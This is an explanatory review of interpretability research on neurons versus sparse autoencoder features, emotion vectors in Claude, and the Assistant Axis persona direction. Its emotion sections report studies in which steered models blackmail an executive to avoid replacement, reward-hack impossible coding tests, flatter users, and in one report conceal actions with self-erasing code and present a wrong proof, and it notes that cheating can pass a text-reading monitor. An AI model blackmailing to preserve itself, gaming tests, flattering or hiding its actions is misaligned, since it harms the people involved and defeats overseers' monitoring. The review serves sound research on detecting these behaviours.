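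A discovered feature also has to reveal something about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to human emotions. The paper points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its features probably reflect patterns in the text that survive being passed through random weights. It is therefore useful to run the autoencoder on a random network as a control.

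Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage as a small rise in loss, the model's average prediction error. Bushnaq argued that this hides how serious the damage is, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

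### Concepts that need more than one direction

Sparse autoencoders also assume one direction per feature, which does not suit the circle of weekdays. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, day k is at

(cos(k × 360°/7), sin(k × 360°/7)),

and going two days forward is a rotation of about 103°. A linear probe can still recognize each day, because the projection onto a day's own direction is 1 for that day and about 0.62 for its neighbours. An autoencoder could likewise give every day a separate feature. But seven separate features do not reveal that Sunday comes next to Monday, and a researcher who inspects them one at a time will miss the circle.

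Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, regards such rings as a mild exception to the hypothesis, since a linear probe can read them, and offers a stronger one. He trained a single steering vector that produced four behaviours, including negative sentiment, each at a different strength. He also trained two vectors that each steered for one task but steered for an unrelated third task when added together.

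Hewitt's vectors show that a steering result at one strength is weak evidence of what happens at another, which is a problem for any study that tests a single strength. They don't show that the model's own concepts behave the same way. One can object that nobody would expect to find such vectors in a model, because Hewitt optimized them to behave as they do. He answers that he sees no reason to call difference-of-means vectors or autoencoder features more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural" precisely.

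### The case that superposition was a misreading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejects the evidence for superposition that he had helped establish. He returns to a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

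He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that each neuron would cover more unrelated things.

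A neuron's pole is one sign of its activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses as training goes on. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

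The experiments on image models are the strongest part of the argument because they change one thing and observe the result, but they don't explain everything in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and reveal curve detectors that were missing among the neurons. Those results come from early layers, whereas the architectural faults Cammarata describes affect later ones.

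The 90% figure is much less certain, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on the weakest activation that is counted and on what qualifies as one job. Counting poles separately also raises the figure, since a neuron that responded to cats when positive and cars when negative would count as two clean poles. It is also easy to find a connection after the fact through a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself". It would help to show raters random pairs of concepts and see how often they call those related too.

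### Are neurons sparse, describable and predictable?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set out in advance three outcomes that would have counted against neurons: single neurons rarely play an identifiable role, they fire on too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or the descriptions are too vague to predict when they fire. They tested for these outcomes in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Cammarata is a co-author and everyone on the paper works at the company Goodfire, so this is not an independent check of Cammarata's essay.

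They first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Then they traced what makes each neuron fire and which later components use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Replacing a neuron's real activations in its high range with predicted ones undid 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could at most undo.

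The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. A model told that a neuron responds to Colorado only has to recognize a passage about Colorado. Telling that passage apart from ones about Utah or skiing would be harder. The 73% is stronger evidence because the test behind it requires predicting the activation at each token and measures the effect on the model.

The sparsity result depends on which neurons one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, the
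share of active neurons the model keeps is about 18% instead of 7.8%, although a better ranking would lower this to 12% for the same rise in loss. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models in all and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table gives the number of neurons needed per token in four families of ordinary models.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
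| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that fire on a token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Cammarata's claim could still hold, because it concerns what each neuron does and not how many fire. But neurons become less practical to interpret, since no one can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. The largest model averages about 4,600 firing neurons per layer across its 62 layers, whereas the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at the layer they covered. The features are fewer partly because the autoencoder discards more of the activation. A fair comparison would hold the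 loss in model performance constant.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the selectivity came from the router sending similar tokens to the same expert. Nobody has checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the word itself.

### One neuron for two people called John

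Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron writes to the residual stream. In their example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who judged the neuron by these prompts would call it polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention that the tool and the author share the name John.

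For both prompts, the gate opens and u · h is negative, so a is negative. If a is −3, the neuron adds −3w, or 3 times −w, and the vector −w raises the score of the token "John". The neuron therefore makes the same contribution in both contexts, which look unrelated only if that contribution is ignored. When a is positive, the gate is almost closed, so in practice the neuron writes only in the −w direction.

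Shone and Dunlap sampled many such cases and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. They used the J-lens, a tool that translates activations into words, to interpret the output vectors. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is somewhat surprising because the evidence for the tuned lens suggested that a feature takes different forms in different layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

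The architecture guarantees part of the main result. Each neuron writes a multiple of its own fixed vector, so its output in two contexts can differ only in size and sign. The open question is whether that vector mixes unrelated concepts, and the J-lens can reveal a mixture only if there are words for both parts. "John" is also an easy case, because the two men share only a name. This close to the end of a 32-layer model, the neuron helps determine the next word and doesn't represent either person. A neuron for ambition, by contrast, would need a meaning that no single word captures.

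### Responding, writing and what would settle the dispute

Separating what a neuron responds to from what it writes resolves some of the disagreement. Nearly all the early evidence for polysemanticity concerned responses, and the John neuron shows that a neuron with mixed responses can still have a single output. Conversely, a neuron could fire only on legal texts but write a vector that favours both "court" and a formal tone.

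| Claim | About | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most neuron poles have one main job (Cammarata) | Mainly responses | Independent raters, with rules fixed in advance, find many unrelated jobs |
| Short descriptions predict firing (Tigges and colleagues) | Responses | Accuracy drops sharply on passages about similar topics |
| A neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts (Shone and Dunlap) | Outputs | Steering with one neuron's output changes unrelated behaviours |
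| The residual stream needs superposition, but neurons do not (Linsefors) | Where concepts share space | A model reliably uses more independent concepts in an MLP than it has neurons |

The last claim comes from Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 neurons writing to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap, but the neurons have much less need for compression. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saves. A recent method for breaking a model's weights into parts also found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, returning to neurons still leaves a reason to train autoencoders on the residual stream, as Templeton and colleagues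 did. Neurons also account only for what the MLPs write to that stream, and attention writes to it too.

Defenders of learned features would have to show that features explain something neurons do not, for the same damage to the model and the same number of active units. They would also have to show that these features do so better than features from a random network. So far, neurons have performed much like autoencoders in practice, with somewhat better steering. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected without labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods.

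Defenders of neurons would have to show that descriptions of neurons hold beyond ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing explanations on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, to see whether they predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The code feature suggests a more direct test for abstract concepts. If neurons are the right unit, one neuron or a small group should respond to bugs in several programming languages but not to typos in prose, and changing its output should make the model treat correct code as faulty.

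## Emotion concepts: whose emotion a representation encodes

Even in a short conversation with a chatbot, an emotion could belong to the user, someone the user mentions, or the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches a chat model to play. A direction associated with fear could represent fear felt by any of them, or only that the subject is frightening.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where all the researchers work. They computed a vector for each emotion, tested whether steering with these vectors changes Claude's behavior, and examined whose emotions the vectors encode.

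### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This made 205,200 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

They then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m(e) is the average over all the stories for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

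v(e) = m(e) − (average of m over all 171 emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as Claude's style of writing fiction. It also removes the topics, because the stories for every emotion cover the same 100.

The last step removes directions along which activations vary even in text without emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to account for half the variation and removed each one from every emotion vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation. Most of the later experiments use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

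The ban on emotion words still leaves some surface cues, because the writer turns to stock gestures instead. In the sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published, two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, as do a guilty one and a desperate one. Two of the five surprised characters go slack-jawed. A vector for nervousness could therefore partly encode sweaty palms.

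### A safe dose and a dangerous one

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured how active each emotion vector was at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the response begins. The vector for the intended emotion was generally the most active, as the "desperate" vector was for the eviction message.

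This shows that the vectors work without the emotion word, but "eviction notice" on its own strongly suggests desperation. For ambition, averaged word meanings were almost as good as the model's activations, and they might do well on these messages too.

A better control keeps the words the same and changes only a number. In the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", a larger X turns an ordinary dose into a life-threatening one. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, feels great, and asks for help getting more. There was no clear difference between the two doses in early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the response.

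The prompts differ by only a single digit, so this result is the best evidence that the vectors reflect more than surface form. It does not establish that they reflect fear, because a larger dose is more dangerous and the vector could be tracking danger instead.

### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (r = 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74. If the vectors influence Claude's choices, changing them should change what it chooses.

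They then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been level with an alternative would now win about 77% of comparisons when steered with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely matched each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). All 35 interventions had the same strength, so strength can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them.

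However, each added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and at this high strength Claude's responses only partly reflected what the activity was. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the unsteered model refused. With "blissful" added at a strength of 0.3, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude losing the content of the activity rather than viewing it more favourably.

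### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The tests of misbehaviour used much weaker steering, at most a tenth of a typical activation's length. In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a company. Claude learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace Alex, that an executive named Kyle is in charge of the replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test, because the released version recognizes such scenarios as tests so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

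The other test uses programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution can meet. In one, Claude must write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible in general. The numbers in each test list happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula can give the right total without adding them up, but a function that uses this formula fails on other lists. Exploiting such a gap between the tests and the task is called reward hacking. The table gives the rates for the blackmail scenario and the list-summing task at a steering strength of 0.05.

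| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away to about 10% with strong steering towards it. If steering only disrupted the model in general, opposite directions would be unlikely to have opposite effects, so these vectors influence whether the model reward hacks.

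The effects depended on more than whether an emotion was positive or negative. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" raised it. Moderate steering towards "angry" also raised it, but with stronger steering Claude told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over Kyle. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Exposing the affair this way doesn't count as blackmail, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

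Steering can also change a decision without changing the tone of the text. In the list-summing task, steering towards "desperate" led Claude to cheat, although its reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor that reads only the text would have had little warning. Steering away from "calm" led to the same cheat, but with outbursts in capital letters.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally politely explained coincidence, but when steered towards "loving", it encouraged the belief and called the user's art a gift.

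### The emotion at this point in the text

The steering results suggest that the "desperate" vector represents Claude's own desperation. But in the blackmail scenario, the vector is also highly active on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. Its activation rises again later, as Claude reasons about how little time is left.

To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages for which the two should differ, such as one from a user who is relaxed about having chest pains. The emotion vectors' activity at the end of the message had almost no correlation with their activity at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). Their activity over the first 20 tokens of the response correlated more strongly with activity at the colon (r = 0.87) than with activity at the end of the message (r = 0.59). The vectors therefore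 seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors track the character's emotions during the story and may return to tracking the Assistant's when it ends.

The model can still connect an emotion to a particular person. In 16 short texts, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence referred to both people again. When that sentence mentioned each person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model can use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier in the text when it becomes relevant, so it doesn't need to keep representing that emotion at every token.

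### Present speaker and other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for separate representations of each speaker's emotion in a conversation. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion at random, for instance an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they then computed four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

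| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two directions in the bottom row were nearly perpendicular, whereas they would be similar if Claude had a fixed direction for "the Assistant is afraid". The two directions for the present speaker's fear (the Assistant's on the Assistant's turns and the human's on the human's turns) resembled each other, as did the two for the other speaker's fear. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same directions. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker directions.

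Othello-GPT similarly encodes the discs on its board as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A linear probe for the Assistant's fear would fail for the same reason as a linear probe for black discs. Sofroniew and colleagues add that Claude may still have a representation specific to the Assistant that they did not find.

Claude answered the message "Hi, Claude" as a frightened person asking for help when steered with the present-speaker direction for fear, but told the user that they were safe when steered with the other-speaker direction for fear. When steered with the other-speaker direction for anger, it apologized. This direction was also most similar to the present-speaker directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", so an other-speaker direction may partly encode how one reacts to the other person's emotion.

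The evidence for this is uneven. The other-speaker direction for nervousness was closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", but steering with it made Claude offer reassurance. Several other responses made little sense, including a welcome to a luxury car dealership. The dialogues may also be biased, because the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions went together naturally.

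Post-training seems to have changed how active the vectors are more than what they represent. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base model and the post-trained model, at the colon before the response. The patterns of activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. After post-training, "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. Post-training gives a chat model a default persona, which other researchers measure along a direction called the Assistant Axis. The model apparently represents this persona's emotions with the same vectors it uses for other characters' emotions. This comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both models.

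### The search for a lasting state

A person who gets terrible news stays sad while talking about something else. To find out whether Claude represents an emotion that persists in this way, Sofroniew and colleagues built texts in which a character's emotion could differ from what the character's words expressed. Each text began with a description of how the character felt. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people. The researchers tested whether a probe could identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using only the activations from the character's own turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

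| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Talks about other people | 83% |

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that their probe for a lasting emotional state had probably learned peculiarities of their artificial dialogues, although it passed the usual test of accuracy on held-out examples. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its activity was very low overall, and the passages that activated it most had little recognizable emotional content.

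The opening descriptions may explain much of the accuracy. They describe the emotion in words, and attention can carry that information to any later token, so a probe could succeed by detecting it there. The character's own lines may also contain clues, which would fit the much lower accuracy on neutral topics. A useful baseline would be a classifier given only the words of the character's turns.

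Claude could still have a lasting emotional state despite the negative result. It could represent the state nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe would miss it. It could also store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed, as it seems to do when a text mentions a person again. Such a state would affect behaviour throughout a conversation without being present in the activations at every token.

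### What a functional emotion is

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their results as evidence of functional emotions, meaning that Claude behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of the emotion concept cause this behaviour. The steering experiments support the causal claim, which would be false if Claude wrote like a desperate person but its representation of desperation had no effect on what it did.

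The term does not imply that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so repeatedly. It also does not imply a mechanism like the human one. Human emotions involve a body, usually last for some time and belong to one person, whereas Claude uses the same vectors for itself, the user and invented characters.

The term "functional emotions" is also less informative than it sounds, because the vectors aren't tied to one character. If Claude wrote a novel with a desperate thief, the "desperate" vector would presumably influence what the thief did next, and the thief would have functional emotions in much the same sense as the Assistant. The practical difference is that the Assistant's choices can have effects outside the text. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly argue against dismissing these representations as mere character simulation, since a chat model does all its work by playing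 a character.

### Replications in open models

Other researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the study on open models. Most of this work examines how the emotion vectors are arranged. In Claude, these vectors differ most along a direction that corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. They differ second most along a direction that corresponds roughly to arousal, which separates intense emotions such as outrage from mild ones such as nostalgia. Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions.

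van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two small chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on stories written by both. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure much more closely, with 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but read the activations from the base model Gemma 2 27B. The table shows how well the first two components match human ratings. For the two small models it gives the best layer.

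| Model | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The valence result clearly carries over to other models, though choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers inflates the small models' scores. The arousal result depends on which model wrote the stories, which suggests that some models make an emotion's intensity easier to detect in their stories. It also depends on the number of emotions. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 with all 171 emotions, but the median fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

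Finding valence in a model's representations is weak evidence that the model does anything sophisticated with emotion. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on the model's token embeddings, which no layer has processed yet, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal, so the layers contribute more to arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the geometry as a sanity check.

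Hollowell had less success with the 12 messages that imply an emotion, where the vector with the highest projection was wrong every time. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average projection over the messages, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 for all of them, but Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count it as a result. The test was also harder than the original, because it used the last token of the user's message instead of the colon before the response.

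The vectors' strongest activations in ordinary text are another reason for caution. For 53% of the emotions, the most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The figure for random directions was 66%, so the emotion vectors peaked on meaningful words only moderately more often. Many of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion, and one passage from a combustion engine patent ranked high for both.

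Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell says they behaved like "a single racing-heart detector". This would be expected if the ban on emotion words had filled the stories with stock bodily sensations. Still, all 171 vectors were more active on stories about their own emotion than on ordinary text, and emotional passages as a whole generally activated them, even when the token with the strongest activation was irrelevant.

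Neither of these replications tested steering. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did intervene, although on a simpler behaviour, classifying tweets as positive or negative. They computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, using short texts labelled by emotion, and tested whether the models need these directions to classify the tweets. A probe given only a text's positions along the eight directions was right about 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger.

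Removing the directions reduced the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did. Khan and colleagues matched the size of the change to the activations in this comparison. On film reviews the difference was only about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These models seem to make little use of the directions for this task, although a probe can easily read sentiment from them. The result has limited bearing on Claude, because Claude is far larger and Sofroniew and colleagues tested it on quite different behaviour.

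### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. A model could represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched, and continue the text to suit it. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate people would also pick up the representation of having no options. Steering with that vector would then work by changing the represented situation.

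Part of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering towards positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones made it less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris attributes this to both vectors putting the model in a situation that calls for care. In another case, the model failed to find a proof and settled for a trivial approach. The "desperate" vector became less active, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof.

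Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain in terms of emotion, but people are often satisfied with work they mistakenly think is finished. Peiris also argues from cases where a model cheats while sounding composed, because he expects a model influenced by desperation to sound desperate. But a representation can affect a model's choice without affecting its tone.

The Tylenol experiment supports Peiris better. The user who has taken 8,000 mg says they feel great, and nobody in the message is afraid, yet the "terrified" vector rises while Claude is still processing the user's words. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation. The experiment gives no reason to describe that assessment as the Assistant's alarm rather than as the model representing danger.

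The dispute matters for using the vectors as a warning system, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest. In some episodes Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation, but gives no results for the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If their activations do not rise while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Running autoencoder features on the reward-hacking episodes could also show whether a representation of the situation becomes active before the "desperate" vector does.

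These comparisons would show how well the two kinds of representation agree, but not which of them a steering vector acts through. Sofroniew and colleagues kept the topic the same for every emotion but left the writer free to invent the circumstances, so each emotion came with its own situation. When the topic was finding a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop, the desperate character had bounced a rent cheque and was selling his belongings, while the guilty one had pawned the ring himself. A better test would use stories in which every character had the same bounced cheque and only the reaction varied, so that a calm character and a desperate one had equally few options. If a "desperate" vector from those stories still made Claude cheat, the situation alone could not explain the cheating.

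## The Assistant: mapping a model's default persona

Claude seems to use the same emotion vectors for the Assistant, the user and invented characters, so those vectors can't distinguish the Assistant from the others. Since 2025, researchers have looked for what distinguishes it in directions that correspond to whole characters or to lasting character traits. The main confounder is wording, as with the lawyer prompt. A direction that separates a pirate from a tax adviser may represent only the pirate's vocabulary.

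### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as malice and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. The researcher writes one prompt that calls for the trait and another for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards responses that score too low. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the remaining responses with the trait and those with its opposite.

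One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil response is to take the money and return the empty wallet. The scoring removes cases in which the model didn't follow the prompt. But each average is over the response tokens, so the vector includes any difference between the two sets of responses, including their wording.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from the default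 Assistant, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

A judge model sorted the responses by whether they fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They used principal component analysis to find the main differences among the vectors. They subtracted the average vector and computed the principal components, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation. Suppose that after the subtraction a reviewer is at (2, 0.5), a consultant at (2, −0.5), a ghost at (−2, 0.5) and a bard at (−2, −0.5). The first component is (1, 0), and it accounts for 4 / 4.25, or 94%, of the variation. The procedure uses no labels, so the researcher has to work out what a component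 means from the roles at its two ends.

In the real models, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The table lists four of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first component.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst |
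| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer |

This component is very similar across models. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models, whereas the highest correlation for the third component is 0.56. The analysis did not include the default Assistant, but when Lu and colleagues projected its average activation onto the components, it was at the far end of the first one, next to the reviewers and analysts. On the other nine components they checked, it was well inside the roles' range.

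The choice of vectors may have contributed to this result. With only 275 roles, at least 102 of the vectors in each model must come from partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI. A component that separates full from partial role-play is therefore less surprising than one that emerged from full role-play alone. The agreement between models also has an ordinary explanation, since all three were presumably trained on similar stories about ghosts and similar reports by analysts.

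### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference of means:

a = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of all fully played roles).

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in all three models, an angle of at most about 45°. They recommend this definition for other models, where the first component may be something else.

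They then steered the models along the axis. One test used 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually accept such a role but still identify as a language model. In the lawyer role, for example, they say they are a language model that can provide legal assistance. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often identified as the character. Qwen, prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, normally answered that it was Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered in the economist role, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones.

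With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is what the average of all the non-Assistant roles looks like, but one would also expect it if the axis were a direction for literary style. The traits most aligned with the two ends of the axis in Qwen fit either explanation. They are transparent, grounded and flexible at the Assistant's end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the other.

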